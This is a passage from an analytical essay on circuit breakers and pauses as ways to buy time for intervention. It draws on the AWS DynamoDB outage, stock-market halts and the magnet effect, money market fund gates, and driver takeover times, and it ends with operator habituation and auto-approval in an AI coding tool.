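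According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)*, a fault in an automated address system cut off DynamoDB, a widely used database service, at 11:48 pm Pacific time on 19 October. Engineers had restored the addresses by 2:25 am, a little over two and a half hours later, but customers' requests for new virtual servers didn't work normally again until 1:50 pm, more than 11 hours after that.

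The delay began with the system that manages AWS's physical machines. It has to keep renewing a temporary registration, called a lease, for each machine, and it can't place new virtual servers on a machine that has no lease. Many leases expired during the database outage. When the database returned, the system tried to renew them, but there were so many that the attempts timed out. Each failed attempt added another to the queue, and the system stopped making progress.

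AWS had no established procedure for this. Its engineers tried several remedies, and at 4:14 am they limited incoming work and began restarting selected machines in the management system, which emptied the queues. All the leases were back by 5:28 am. The system that sends network settings to new virtual servers then had its own large backlog, which took until 10:36 am to clear. The engineers began to relax the limits at 11:23 am.

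Rate limiting therefore lasted much of the morning and caused many customer requests to fail. The limits and the restarts happened together, so nobody knows how either would have worked alone. But the order of events supports the simulations, since fixing the database didn't end the overload, but reducing the load and emptying the queues apparently did.

Some work can wait more easily than other work. When Lambda, an AWS service that runs small programs on demand, was short of machines that morning, engineers held back tasks that could run later so that requests with someone waiting for an answer could go first. They then eased the limits gradually and cleared the backlog by 2:15 pm. A simulation that counted every delayed task equally would not show the benefit of putting those requests first.

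The slow restart also caused false triggers elsewhere. AWS automatically stops sending traffic to servers that fail a health check. Some new servers failed because their network settings hadn't arrived, then passed, then failed again, so the automatic checks removed healthy capacity from service. Engineers switched off part of this automation at 9:36 am. AWS now plans to rate-limit this safety mechanism by capping how much capacity it can remove at once. AWS also plans to limit incoming work based on queue length and to test the recovery procedure.

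### Activity that moves elsewhere

A halt in one place may only move the harm elsewhere. If an exchange stops trading a share that investors can also trade on other exchanges, investors might all rush to those exchanges and cause a worse crash in a smaller market.

This didn't happen in Frankfurt. Clapham, Gomber and Panz, in *Coordination of Circuit Breakers?*, studied 2,337 interruptions in the shares of Germany's largest companies between 2011 and 2015. Each time, the main exchange, Xetra, replaced continuous trading with a call auction for a little over two minutes. Three smaller exchanges had no such rule and stayed open, but the value of trading on them fell by 86 per cent. Xetra's share of trading rose from 66 to 79 per cent, even though its trading also fell.

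High-frequency traders probably explain much of this. They compare prices on several exchanges, and without a current price from Xetra, trading elsewhere became riskier for them. Without them, the gap between buying and selling prices on the smaller exchanges became about four times as wide, which made trading more expensive for everyone else. A simulation that counted only the volume of trade moving elsewhere would miss this cost.

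Clapham and colleagues conclude that exchanges don't need to coordinate their circuit breakers as long as traders turn to the main exchange in a crisis. This may not hold everywhere, as they also cite a study of delayed openings on the New York Stock Exchange in which trading elsewhere increased, at very high cost and with large price swings. In the survey *Circuit Breakers*, 20 of 29 exchanges supported coordination, although only 32 per cent of those with circuit breakers already coordinated them with other exchanges.

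Investors can also turn to other shares. Brugler, Linton and colleagues (2018), in *The cross-sectional spillovers of single stock circuit breakers*, examined about 170 halts in London in July and August 2011. They compared all the other shares during halts and at similar times when one share had only come within 1 per cent of its halt limit. This is stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison. The other shares became calmer during halts, and the amount of trading in them didn't change significantly.

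In *Intraday Rallies and Crashes*, Cui and Gozluklu found the opposite in the United States, where trading and price swings spilled over from halted shares to others. Brugler and colleagues suggest that the American rule responded to a different kind of event. They also warn that their London data don't include a severe market-wide crisis.

During China's 2015 stock market crash, price limits and trading suspensions made many shares impossible to sell. Investors who had borrowed money still had to reduce their debts, and according to NBER's *Leverage, Fire Sales, and the 2015 Chinese Stock Market Crash*, they sold their other shares much more heavily when limits blocked the sale of some holdings. VoxChina's *Trading Restriction as a Channel of Financial Contagion* describes mutual funds also selling the shares they still could, to repay customers who wanted their money back, which drove the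 prices of those shares down further. *Margin Trading and Leverage Management* (Bian, Da and colleagues, 2021) also finds that the price limits spread the trouble between shares.

The difference between Frankfurt and China may be whether people could wait. Most traders can put off a sale for two minutes, but an investor whose lender wants money today can't wait for a price limit to expire. Suppose she has to raise $100,000 and would normally sell $20,000 of each of five stocks. If she can't sell two of them, she has to sell about $33,000 of each of the other three, two thirds more than normal. A simulation with only one stock, or with no forced sales, can't show this effect.

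### Plotting time against cost

Researchers can compare designs by plotting the usable time each one gains against its yearly cost. The table gives figures for the company with the worm, assuming 50 activations a year, two of them for real incidents, and a cost that rises with the square of the pause's length, as in the backlog calculation. The pause with the higher threshold starts only 20 times a year, but it comes too late in one out of four real incidents.

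| Design | Average usable time gained | Chance of acting in time | Cost a year | Losses prevented minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-minute pause | 5 minutes | 50% | $0.2 million | $2.8 million |
| 10-minute pause | 10 minutes | 69% | $0.9 million | $4.1 million |
| 15-minute pause | 15 minutes | 81% | $2.0 million | $4.1 million |
| 15-minute pause that cuts off monitoring | 11 minutes | 72% | $2.0 million | $3.3 million |
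| 15-minute pause with a higher threshold | 11 minutes | 65% | $0.8 million | $3.8 million |
| 30-minute pause | 30 minutes | 94% | $8.0 million | −$0.5 million |

The company can discard a design if another one gains more time for the same money or less. This rules out the pause that cuts off monitoring, because the ordinary 15-minute pause costs the same and gains four more minutes. To choose between the remaining designs, the company has to decide what the extra minutes are worth. The 30-minute pause gains by far the most time, but at 50 activations a year it costs more than it saves.

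Average time can be misleading, though. The higher threshold gains slightly more time on average than the 10-minute pause, for slightly less money, but it adds 15 minutes in most incidents and none in the rest, and the operator is in time less often. Researchers should make a second plot with the chance of acting in time on the vertical axis. Both plots should show the cost in the worst tenth of runs, because a design with a low average cost may occasionally fail to restart.

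## Participants who anticipate the halt

A worm writer who knows about a throttle can slow the worm down to avoid it. Traders who expect a halt hurry instead. If the exchange may soon close for the day, anyone who might need cash has a reason to sell now. Those sales push the price closer to the threshold, which gives other traders the same reason. Researchers call this the magnet effect.

Traders who rush to sell before a halt can use up much of the time it adds. Suppose a price fall would do serious harm 20 minutes after the first sign, and a 15-minute halt extends that to 35. If the rush shortens the same fall to ten minutes of trading, people have 25 minutes to intervene, only five more than without the halt. If the fall takes less than five minutes of trading, they have less time than without the halt.

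### Why optimists sell near the threshold

In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) derive the magnet effect from an equilibrium model, in which every investor makes the best choice given her beliefs and prices adjust until all the shares have a willing owner. The effect can appear without anyone panicking. An earlier draft by Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) gives detailed numbers.

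The model covers one trading day. Two groups of investors trade safe bonds and shares that pay out once, at the end of the day. They trade because they disagree about the payout. In the draft's main example, optimists start with 90 per cent of the wealth and judge the shares correctly. Pessimists expect the payout's daily growth rate to be 2 percentage points lower than it is. The optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy extra shares.

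Without a halt, the price is an average of what optimists and pessimists think the shares are worth, weighted by their wealth. A halt might close the exchange for the rest of the day if the price falls 5 per cent below its opening level. An optimist who still owed money at that point couldn't sell if the news got worse, and she could lose everything. Investors in this model refuse any risk of that, so the optimists sell shares to pay off all their debts before the market closes. The price has to fall until the pessimists will buy those shares, so the closing price depends only on the pessimists' opinion, however little wealth they have.

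Suppose that a quarter of the way through the day, the shares are worth $100 to the optimists and $98.50 to the pessimists, who own a fifth of the wealth. Without a halt, the price would be $99.70. If a halt is about to close the market, the price is $98.50, or 1.2 per cent lower. This is the largest gap in the draft at that time of day. Three quarters of the way through the day, the gap is at most 0.3 per cent, because the two groups have less time left to disagree about.

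Oddly, the threat of closure lowers the price more when there are fewer pessimists. If pessimists owned half the wealth, the price without a halt would already be $99.25, and the threat could lower it by only 75 cents.

The optimists anticipate this, so they start to sell before the price reaches the threshold. Each piece of bad news then moves the price further than it otherwise would. In the draft, volatility (the typical size of price changes, expressed per day) never exceeds about 3.2 per cent without a halt. With a halt, it reaches 6 per cent at the threshold early in the day and 4.5 per cent late in the day.

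Higher volatility makes the halt more likely. If the price is 1 per cent above the threshold and moves at random with a daily volatility of 3.2 per cent, it has a 26 per cent chance of reaching the threshold within half an hour of trading in New York. At a volatility of 4.5 per cent, the chance rises to 42 per cent, and the median time to reach the threshold falls from 84 minutes to 42. When the price is only 0.1 per cent above the threshold, the higher volatility makes little difference, raising the chance from 91 to 94 per cent. Volatility hardly changes when the price is far from the threshold. The magnet effect is therefore strongest at a moderate distance.

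Chen and colleagues warn that prices from before the rule existed will make halts look rarer than they will be once participants anticipate them, so a regulator who relies on those prices may set a threshold that is too easily reached.

A researcher can also miss the problem by measuring only the largest price swings. In the draft, the halt reduces the number of days when the highest and lowest prices differ by more than 6 per cent, but increases the number when they differ by 4.5 to 6 per cent. The halt does prevent the very lowest prices, which protects investors whose lenders would otherwise force them to sell.

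The model probably overstates the effect of a short halt, because its market stays closed for the rest of the day. An investor who can sell again in 15 minutes has less reason to pay off all her debts before the halt. The effect also weakens if investors own many safe bonds, since optimists then need to borrow less.

Chen and colleagues find that a halt can make investors better or worse off overall, depending on why they trade. Some trade to share risk. For example, a pension fund that can't afford more losses might sell to someone who can. A halt blocks such sales, which leaves both sides worse off. Others trade on mistaken beliefs, and a halt stops them from losing more. In Chen and colleagues' first draft, pessimistic investors keep more of their wealth on average when the market can close.

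### When a halt starts a run and when it stops one

Traders may also sell early because they fear that others will sell first, as customers do when they withdraw money in a bank run. *Financial Market Runs*, by Bernardo and Welch, applies this idea to shares. *Circuit Breakers and Market Runs*, by Draus and Van Achter (2012), includes a halt in its model.

Each trader owns one share, which will be worth $100 on average if she keeps it. Trading takes place in two rounds. With probability s, every trader who still has a share in the second round needs cash and must sell. A market maker buys whatever they sell but pays less as his holdings grow. Suppose that if a fraction α of traders sell in the first round, they get 100 − 10α dollars each, and in a forced sale the rest get 100 − 10(1 + α) dollars each.

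Traders sell early until selling and waiting are equally good:

100 − 10α = s × [100 − 10(1 + α)] + (1 − s) × 100

This gives α = s/(1 − s). If the chance of a forced sale is 20 per cent, a quarter of traders sell early. If it is 50 per cent or more, everyone does, even though the forced sale may never happen.

If the exchange blocks all trading in a round where the price would fall by more than $8, traders who need cash and can't sell get nothing for their shares.

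| Chance of a forced sale | Traders who sell early without a halt | Traders who sell early with a halt |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 50% |
| 20% | 25% | none |
| 50% | all | none |

When the chance of a forced sale is 5 per cent, the halt makes the outcome much worse. If some traders have already sold, a forced sale in the second round would lower the price by another $10, so the exchange would block it. A trader who waits therefore has a 5 per cent chance of getting nothing, and her share is worth only $95 to her. Traders sell early until the price drops to $95, by which point half of them have sold.

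When traders have a 20 per cent chance of needing cash, waiting is worth only $80 to a trader who expects the exchange to block a later sale, so they all try to sell in the first round. Their sales would lower the price by $10, so the exchange blocks them. By the second round, the traders know whether they need cash. If they do, they sell and the price falls to $90. The exchange allows this because it now measures falls from $92, the lowest price it would have allowed in the first round.

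With these numbers, the halt causes early selling when the chance of a forced sale is below 8 per cent and prevents it above that. The amount of early selling depends heavily on how bad it is to be locked in. If an unsold share were still worth $80 to someone who needed cash, only 10 per cent of traders would sell early at the 5 per cent level, instead of half.

In *Circuit breakers and market runs*, Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024) reach a similar conclusion with a later version of the model. When a future shock is unlikely but possible, a tight halt limits how much early sellers can lose, so too many traders sell early. They think this fits what happened in China.

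### China's four-day experiment

In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker for the whole stock market. Trading stopped for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 index fell 5 per cent below the previous close, and for the rest of the day if it fell 7 per cent.

The index hit both thresholds on 4 January, the first day of the rule. According to Chen and colleagues, the index took only seven minutes after the 15-minute halt to fall from the first threshold to the second. On 7 January it hit both again, and the whole session lasted 30 minutes, including the 15-minute halt. The authorities suspended the rule that day.

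Two falls of 5 per cent in four days don't prove that the rule caused them. If Chinese share prices moved at random with a volatility of 3 per cent a day, the figure in Chen's model, the index would fall 5 per cent on about 9 per cent of days. It would do so at least twice in about one in 25 four-day periods, which is unlikely but not extraordinary. At a volatility of 2 per cent, this would happen in less than one in 1,000 such periods.

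The speed of the fall after reopening is harder to explain by chance. With a volatility of 3 per cent, the chance of prices falling from the first threshold to the second within seven minutes is less than one in 10,000. If volatility doubles near a threshold, as the model predicts, the chance is about 4 per cent. But prices are also more volatile on days when they have already fallen 5 per cent, even without a halt, so we can't tell from these odds whether the fall was due to fear of the closure or ordinary panic.

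The gap between the thresholds was only 2 percentage points, so a trader who saw the market reopen at −5 per cent could easily find herself unable to sell until the next day. The 15-minute halt gave traders time to consider this risk, and for many of them the sensible decision may have been to sell as soon as trading resumed.

Price ceilings provide better evidence of anticipation. During the market's collapse, a small group of shares rose to their daily price ceilings. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) found that the pull of these ceilings grew when a market-wide halt was more likely. By one measure, it was six times as strong when the index came within 3 per cent of the threshold for a halt. Bad news about the economy should have pushed these shares down, so buyers may have been hurrying to buy before trading stopped, but the result depends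 on only a few shares.

Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, found that the halts delayed prices from adjusting to news and contributed to volatility and speculation. They point out that individual investors dominate the Chinese market, so the results may not carry over to markets where large institutions do most of the trading.

### Nine halts in March 2020

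Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, studied nine market-wide halts in six countries during March 2020. They fitted a curve to the trading before each halt and found that price movements were accelerating and traders' behaviour was becoming more alike. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy likewise describes the American price falls that month as large and accelerating towards the threshold.

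Some acceleration would appear even if nobody feared a halt, because researchers who study halts look only at days when the price reached the threshold. Random price paths that reach a threshold also seem to speed up just before reaching it. With a volatility of 3 per cent a day, such a path is on average 1.5 per cent above the threshold 40 minutes before reaching it and 0.8 per cent above it ten minutes before, so it falls about as far in the last ten minutes as in the previous half-hour. A fair test would compare the observed acceleration with that of random paths, or with days when the price crossed the same level and no halt followed.

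The study's results also conflict with Chen's model, which predicts more trading and wilder prices near the threshold. Before most of the nine halts, trading volume fell and the market became steadier. Perhaps buyers withdrew, so a few sales were enough to move the price. That would still be a magnet effect, but simulating it would require buyers who withdraw as well as sellers who hurry to sell.

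Dong and colleagues then built an agent-based model with price limits, which reproduced the main patterns in the data. They stress that market conditions and traders' behaviour affect both how often the price hits a limit and how strong the magnet effect is.

### Telling anticipation from bad news

Halts are rare, so Chen and colleagues tested their model mainly on days without one. Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* reports that they used trades in E-Mini futures from 2013 to 2020 to measure the distance to the nearest threshold. Consistent with the model, volatility rose at an increasing rate as the distance shrank, trading increased, and sharp falls became more likely than sharp rises.

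This evidence also fits a simpler explanation. The market nears the threshold only after a big fall, and big falls usually come with bad news, heavy trading and large price swings. To separate the two explanations, researchers need to compare days with equally bad news but a different risk of a halt. The American rules allow such a comparison, because a 7 per cent fall after 3:25 pm doesn't stop trading. If fear of the halt matters, a market that is down 6 per cent should behave differently at 3:15 and at 3:30. But such afternoons are very rare, and trading near the close follows unusual patterns anyway.

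The American evidence against a strong magnet effect is indirect. Chen himself told Vereckey that there were "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as the index approached the threshold in March 2020. He takes this as a sign that the market might have been fine without the halts. The calming effect reported in *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* doesn't rule out a magnet effect, because a halt can calm the market afterwards even if fear of it sped up the fall.

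The findings probably differ partly because the effect is negligible far from the threshold, so a study that averages over a whole day will find a smaller effect than one that looks only at the last 1 per cent before the threshold. The length of the halt probably matters too, since at 7 per cent a US trader faces a 15-minute wait, while a Chinese trader faced closure for the day.

Different investors can also produce the same pattern for different reasons. VoxChina's *Daily Price Limits and the Magnet Effect* describes speculators in Shenzhen who profit by pushing a share up to its daily limit and selling it the next day. This can move the price to the limit even if nobody fears being locked in. Sifat and Mohamad (2020) review the extensive research on the subject in *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets*.

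Theorists also disagree. The Golub Center notes that a magnet effect tends to appear in models that follow prices close to the threshold. Halts look better in models where some traders know more than others, because a pause gives information time to spread.

### Withdrawal gates in money market funds

The same rush can happen without an exchange. A money market fund pools investors' cash and lends it out for short periods, and investors expect to be able to withdraw their money on any day. Under rules that the SEC adopted in 2014, many American funds could stop withdrawals for up to ten business days, known as closing a gate, or charge a fee of up to 2 per cent on them if the fund's weekly liquid assets (cash and whatever it could turn into cash within a week) fell below 30 per cent of its total assets.

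Funds published this percentage every day, so investors could watch their own withdrawals push a fund towards the threshold. Suppose a fund has $10 billion, 40 per cent of it liquid, and pays withdrawals from its liquid assets. After investors withdraw about $1.4 billion, or one-seventh of the fund, it has $2.6 billion of liquid assets out of $8.6 billion. That puts it at the threshold and the remaining investors at risk of a gate.

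In two weeks of March 2020, investors withdrew about 30 per cent of the money, roughly $100 billion, from publicly offered institutional prime funds, which lend to companies and banks and serve large investors. No fund suspended withdrawals, but the possibility that one might seems to have encouraged investors to leave. They also had good reason to worry about the loans, so it is hard to separate the two motives, as it is with the evidence from share markets.

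In 2023 the SEC removed the gates, ended the link between liquid assets and fees, and raised the minimum for weekly liquid assets from 30 to 50 per cent. Institutional prime funds now generally have to charge a fee when investors withdraw more than 5 per cent of the fund in a day, so that those who leave pay the cost of leaving. A large investor can still try to withdraw before the fee applies, but a fee does less harm than a gate to someone who needs cash.

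### Simulating traders who expect a halt

A researcher who wants to simulate traders who hurry to sell before a halt can choose between three methods.

The simplest way to model anticipation is to give the agents a fixed rule, such as "sell twice as often when the price is within 1 per cent of the threshold". This is quick and easy to understand, but it assumes the magnet effect, so the simulation can't show whether the effect would arise without the rule. Fixed rules are still useful for estimating how strong the effect would have to be before a halt no longer gained time.

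Learning agents try several responses and repeat those that have worked. They may discover on their own that selling before a halt is profitable, and they can also show how behaviour changes between the first halt and the tenth. However, they need many halts to learn from, while real traders see very few. Traders in China experienced halts on only two days, and had read about the rule beforehand.

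In an equilibrium model, investors' expectations have to match what actually happens. In Chen's draft, the opening price sets the threshold, which affects when the market may close, and the risk of closure in turn affects what investors will pay at the opening. Chen and colleagues solve for the opening price that is consistent with all of this and prove that there is only one.

Most agent-based models are too complicated to solve in this way, but the researcher can rerun them until behaviour settles:

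1. Run the market many times with agents who expect no halts, and record how often a halt follows at each distance from the threshold.
2. Give these frequencies to the agents as their expectations, and run the market again.
3. Repeat until the frequencies stop changing.

Suppose that at 1 per cent from the threshold, the chance of a halt is 26 per cent if traders don't expect one, and rises by 0.4 percentage points for each percentage point of probability they assign to a halt. If each run of the simulation uses the previous run's result as the traders' expectation, the estimate rises from 26 per cent to 36, then 41, and settles at about 43. A researcher who stopped after the first run would miss two fifths of the halts. If each expected point added more than one point to the real chance, the estimate would keep rising until a halt was almost certain.

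In the market-runs model, traders who expect others to sell have more reason to sell, so a simulation might settle on calm or on a run depending on what the traders expect at the start. The researcher should therefore begin some series of simulations with agents who are sure a halt is coming.

A simulation can measure the effect of anticipation by running three markets with the same random numbers: one with no halt, one with a halt that the agents don't know about, and one with a halt that they expect. The effect of anticipation is the difference between the second and third markets. The bad news is identical in each market, so it can't explain that difference, as it might in real data.

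None of this shows that real people would behave like the agents. Magnani and Munro (2018), in *Dynamic Runs and Circuit Breakers*, put people in a laboratory market where participants fear having to sell later, to test whether a halt gives them a chance to cool off. Wang and Saxena's method could also be adapted by telling the language models about the halt and asking them again what they would do.

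### Thresholds that cause less of a rush

The obvious remedy is a wider threshold, though it also starts the halt later. Chen recommends setting the threshold in proportion to the market's normal volatility, so China's should have been wider than America's. If prices moved randomly with a volatility of 3 per cent a day, widening the threshold from 5 to 7 per cent would cut halts from 9 per cent of days to under 2 per cent. *Market Behaviors under the Stock Index Circuit Breaker using an Agent-based Approach*, by Dong, Li and colleagues, also finds that tighter thresholds trigger more often, and that halts become more likely when traders pay more attention to the index.

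Another option is to trigger the halt by volatility instead of price. In *Price dynamics with circuit breakers*, Lera, Sornette and Ulmann (2024) model investors whose expectation of a halt feeds back into the price. When the halt has a price threshold, volatility rises before the trigger and the price drifts towards it. These side effects are milder with a volatility threshold, possibly because traders can't identify a particular price at which they will be unable to trade.

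But traders can estimate volatility too, and a rush to sell raises it, so nervous traders could still set off the halt. How the exchange measures volatility also matters. A price that falls by exactly 1 per cent every minute has no volatility if the exchange measures changes around their average, but high volatility if it measures them from zero. Researchers should let the agents learn about the new trigger before concluding that it works better.

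Halts could also depend on signs that the market has stopped working. Chen suggests looking for direct evidence of disorderly trading. WatersTechnology's *Cass Questions Circuit Breakers in New Study* reports a proposal by Cespa and Foucault for "liquidity breakers" alongside the usual price-based ones. A liquidity breaker might stop trading when almost nobody is offering to buy, and leave the market open during a steep but orderly fall. But if market makers expected the halt and withdrew their offers early, they would trigger it.

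Bongaerts and colleagues propose a circuit breaker whose strictness depends on the risk. It would be loose when many traders probably need cash now, so that they can sell, and tight when a shortage is fairly likely later, so that they don't sell out of fear. In some conditions there would be no circuit breaker. The exchange would have to estimate these probabilities correctly, and traders would have to know the rule well enough to respond as they do in the model.

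An exchange could also keep its threshold secret or vary it at random, an idea Draus and Van Achter trace to Subrahmanyam in 1995. Traders then couldn't time their sales to the last moment, but they might start selling sooner to be safe. *Breaking news* describes a related trade-off in which simple, transparent rules are appealing but can keep prices from reflecting news at once and create bad incentives.

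The exchange can also reduce the loss from being caught in a halt. In the market-runs example, raising the value of a locked-in share from nothing to $80 cut early selling from 50 to 10 per cent. Shorter halts would have a similar effect, but they give people less time to decide what to do.

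## Operators who use up the extra time

Traders who expect a halt rush to sell, which leaves less time to intervene. The people who are supposed to intervene can also use up the extra time by responding more slowly. Driving simulators provide the best measurements of this, because researchers give real people a known number of seconds to take over from an automated car.

### How long drivers take to respond

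The simulated cars mostly drive themselves, and the driver can often read or watch a film. When the car meets something it can't handle, such as a crash blocking the lane, it issues a takeover request. The time budget runs from this request to the moment the car would hit the obstacle or reach another limit of its abilities. The takeover time runs from the request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. The takeover buffer is the budget minus the takeover time, so a driver who brakes three seconds into a seven-second budget has a four-second buffer.

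The time budget is the time available, but the takeover time is only part of the time required, because the driver still has to get round the obstacle after taking over. A driver who starts to brake half a second before impact has taken over within the budget but will probably still crash.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, collected 520 takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The times averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Each is an average for a group of drivers, so individual drivers must vary even more. The longest time came from drivers who had a 60-second countdown and took over, on average, about 20 seconds into it, not from unusually slow people.

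Nearly all of these studies used simulators, and takeover times on real roads can be quite different. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, cite 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers and calculate an average takeover time of only 1.14 seconds. Those drivers may have been watching the road more closely than someone watching a film would. It can also be hard to decide when to start timing on real roads. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) notes that drivers often step in without any request from the car.

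### Drivers take longer when they have longer

When Zhang and colleagues compared long and short time budgets within the same study, drivers with the longer budget took 1.35 seconds longer on average to take over. *Toward Computational Simulations of Behavior During Automated Driving Takeovers* (McDonald, Alambeigi and colleagues, 2019) estimated that each extra second of budget added 0.27 seconds to the takeover time across studies with budgets of 3 to 30 seconds. An earlier analysis it cites found an increase of 0.33 seconds for budgets between 5 and 7.8 seconds.

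On the lower estimate, a driver whose car gives her ten seconds instead of five uses up about 1.35 of the extra seconds and adds the other 3.65 to her buffer. The per-second estimate is less reliable than the comparison within studies, because experiments with long time budgets also tend to use less urgent situations. But drivers of ordinary cars in emergencies similarly take 0.2 to 0.3 seconds longer to act for each extra second they have.

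Slow drivers probably use up more of the extra time than average ones, because the spread of takeover times grows with the mean. Suppose drivers with a five-second budget take 2.5 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 38 per cent of the mean, about the same as in one group of young drivers in the 2026 review. If the times are lognormal, one driver in a hundred takes more than 5.5 seconds and misses the deadline. With a ten-second budget, a driver at that cutoff takes 8.5 seconds, which meets the deadline but uses three of the five extra seconds.

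The averages also leave out anyone who never responded. Zhang and colleagues note that this makes the published times too short, and that crashes depend on extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep. They warn against using their results to decide how long a time budget must be to be safe.

Drivers probably make better decisions with some of the extra time they use. Zhang and colleagues distinguish between how fast drivers can respond and how fast they want to. With more time, people check their mirrors and adjust their seating position before they take the wheel. McDonald and colleagues report that giving drivers little time leads to more crashes, harder braking and less steady steering.

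Operators can respond too quickly. In the simulator study *How Does Approaching a Lead Vehicle and Monitoring Request Affect Drivers’ Takeover Performance?*, some drivers pressed the takeover button before looking back at the road, so for a moment nobody was watching it. Without an early warning, 18 to 26 per cent of drivers did this, depending on the scenario. When the car first asked them to monitor the road and only later to take over, the share fell below 2.6 per cent. Takeover times were also generally shorter, at 0.4 to 3.4 seconds instead of 1.3 to 4.0, but they exclude the time drivers had already spent looking at the road after the first request.

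### Is a buffer of five to six seconds best?

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, tested 57 drivers in a simulator at Delft University of Technology. The car drove itself at 100 km/h along a two-lane motorway while the driver did a memory task. Seven seconds from a crash ahead, the car beeped and prompted the driver to take over, and the driver then had to change lanes and overtake. Each driver did this nine times, with three levels of traffic and three levels of memory-task difficulty.

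No drivers crashed, and those with buffers of five to six seconds were the most satisfied and felt the least at risk. They also braked more gently and stayed further from a collision than drivers with short buffers. Liang and colleagues conclude that five to six seconds is about right and that a longer buffer would add little.

However, the budget was always seven seconds, so a driver had a buffer of five to six seconds only if she took over within one or two. The experiment therefore compared fast takeovers with slow ones. Fast drivers may do better because they are more alert or more skilled, and a longer buffer wouldn't make a slow driver more alert or skilled. To find out what a longer buffer does, researchers would have to randomly assign drivers different budgets. The experiment also can't show what happens with buffers above seven seconds, because no driver could have one.

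The drivers wanted more time. After takeovers of up to three seconds, they would typically have liked a buffer of 6.35 seconds, and after slower takeovers they would have liked 5.30 seconds. Liang and colleagues propose that the car should predict each driver's takeover time and add the appropriate buffer. A driver who needs two seconds would get 8.35 seconds, and one who needs five would get 10.3. Compared with the drivers' stated wishes, this rule's average error was 13 per cent smaller than that of a fixed seven seconds, but none of the drivers has driven with it.

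Liang and colleagues also cite experiments with differing results on the best length. In one, drivers who tried margins of three to six seconds liked four best. In another, which tested two-stage warnings, drivers preferred seven seconds between the stages, and with nine they paid more attention to whatever else they were doing. In their 2026 review, Liang and colleagues argue that results improve as the time budget lengthens and then get worse. For example, drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues don't estimate which length gives the best results.

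### Cars that slow down during the handover

A car can also lengthen the budget by braking while it waits for the driver. *Influence of automated brake application on take-over situations* (2014) tested this in BMW's driving simulator with 48 people in three groups of 16. Without braking, the budget was five seconds. Gentle braking extended it to 5.50 seconds, and firmer braking to 6.09.

The researchers found no statistical evidence that braking made takeovers faster or better, though they saw signs of a benefit in measures such as the time left before a collision. The experiment was probably too small to tell. By McDonald's estimate, an extra 1.09 seconds of time budget would lengthen the takeover time by 0.3 seconds and the buffer by 0.8. If individual takeover times have a standard deviation of about one second, the difference between two groups of 16 has a standard error of 0.35 seconds.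 Each person drove in four scenarios, which makes the comparison a little more precise, but a change of 0.3 seconds would still be easy to miss.

The car could slow to a complete stop instead. In *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, a simulated car lets the driver lie back and sometimes sleep. To hand over control, it raises the backrest, sounds an alarm and gives the driver 30 seconds to take over before it stops. Like a hold point, stopping removes the driver's deadline, but traffic from behind may still endanger the stationary car.

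### Why months matter more than minutes

Simulator experiments may overestimate how well people respond over the long term. In the studies that Zhang and colleagues collected, people were about one second faster at their second takeover than at their first, and about half a second faster if they could anticipate the request. Most of the studies tested the same people under several conditions, so their drivers had recent practice and knew that another emergency was probably coming.

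An operator may work with a slowdown for years and see a real emergency only twice a year. Over that time she may start to respond later, approve things out of habit, or have more systems to supervise, so that requests wait in a queue. These changes need separate measurements because they have different remedies.

### Responding later

If an operator used up 27 per cent of any extra time, as drivers do, a 15-minute pause would make her response four minutes slower, the same delay that losing her monitoring software caused. This is little more than a guess, because drivers' reactions over a few seconds may be a poor guide to an operator's over 15 minutes.

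False triggers could do more damage. In the company with the worm, only two of the 50 pauses a year were for real incidents. An operator who has hurried to her desk 48 times for nothing may well respond more slowly the next time. If she ignored one pause in five, her chance of stopping a real worm would fall from 81 to 65 per cent, even if she responded to the others as quickly as before.

### Approving by habit

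Habit makes people respond faster. An engineer who approves software updates may spend 40 minutes on each one in her first month and ten seconds a year later. A study that measured only her response time would record a large improvement, even if she had stopped reviewing the updates carefully.

If one update in 200 is faulty, an operator who approves everything unread is still right 99.5 per cent of the time. With one update a day, she would go more than six months on average before approving a faulty one, so her experience would seem to justify the habit. When she let through 8 per cent of faulty updates, a faulty update reached about 890 machines on average. If habit raised that share to 30 per cent, the average would rise to about 3,070.

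In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which includes figures on how people's approvals change as they gain experience with Claude Code. This program writes and runs software, and by default it asks the user before it takes many kinds of action. Users can also have every action approved automatically. New users did this in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions of experience did it in more than 40 per cent.

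The experienced users also interrupted the program more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (a turn is the work the program does in response to one message), compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic suggests that new users rarely need to interrupt because they check each action before it happens, while experienced users let the program run and step in when something looks wrong.

This interpretation is plausible, and the figures count against the idea that experienced users stop paying attention. But Anthropic sells the program and has an interest in showing that its users remain in control. Users who reach 750 sessions may also have been more confident from the start than those who gave up after ten. More importantly, the number of interruptions doesn't show whether they came in time or how many mistakes went unnoticed. Users can interrupt a harmful action only if they see it coming,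 whereas a required approval stops the program before it acts. Approval is safer for actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting the only copy of a file, as long as the user reads the request.

### More to supervise

A good slowdown can make an operator look underused. Her manager sees that she is busy only half the time and that nothing has gone wrong, so he gives her more systems to look after.

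Say she deals with alerts in the order they arrive and takes four minutes over each one on average. If alerts arrive at random and some take much longer than others, the average time from an alert's arrival to the end of her work on it is

4 / (1 − load) minutes

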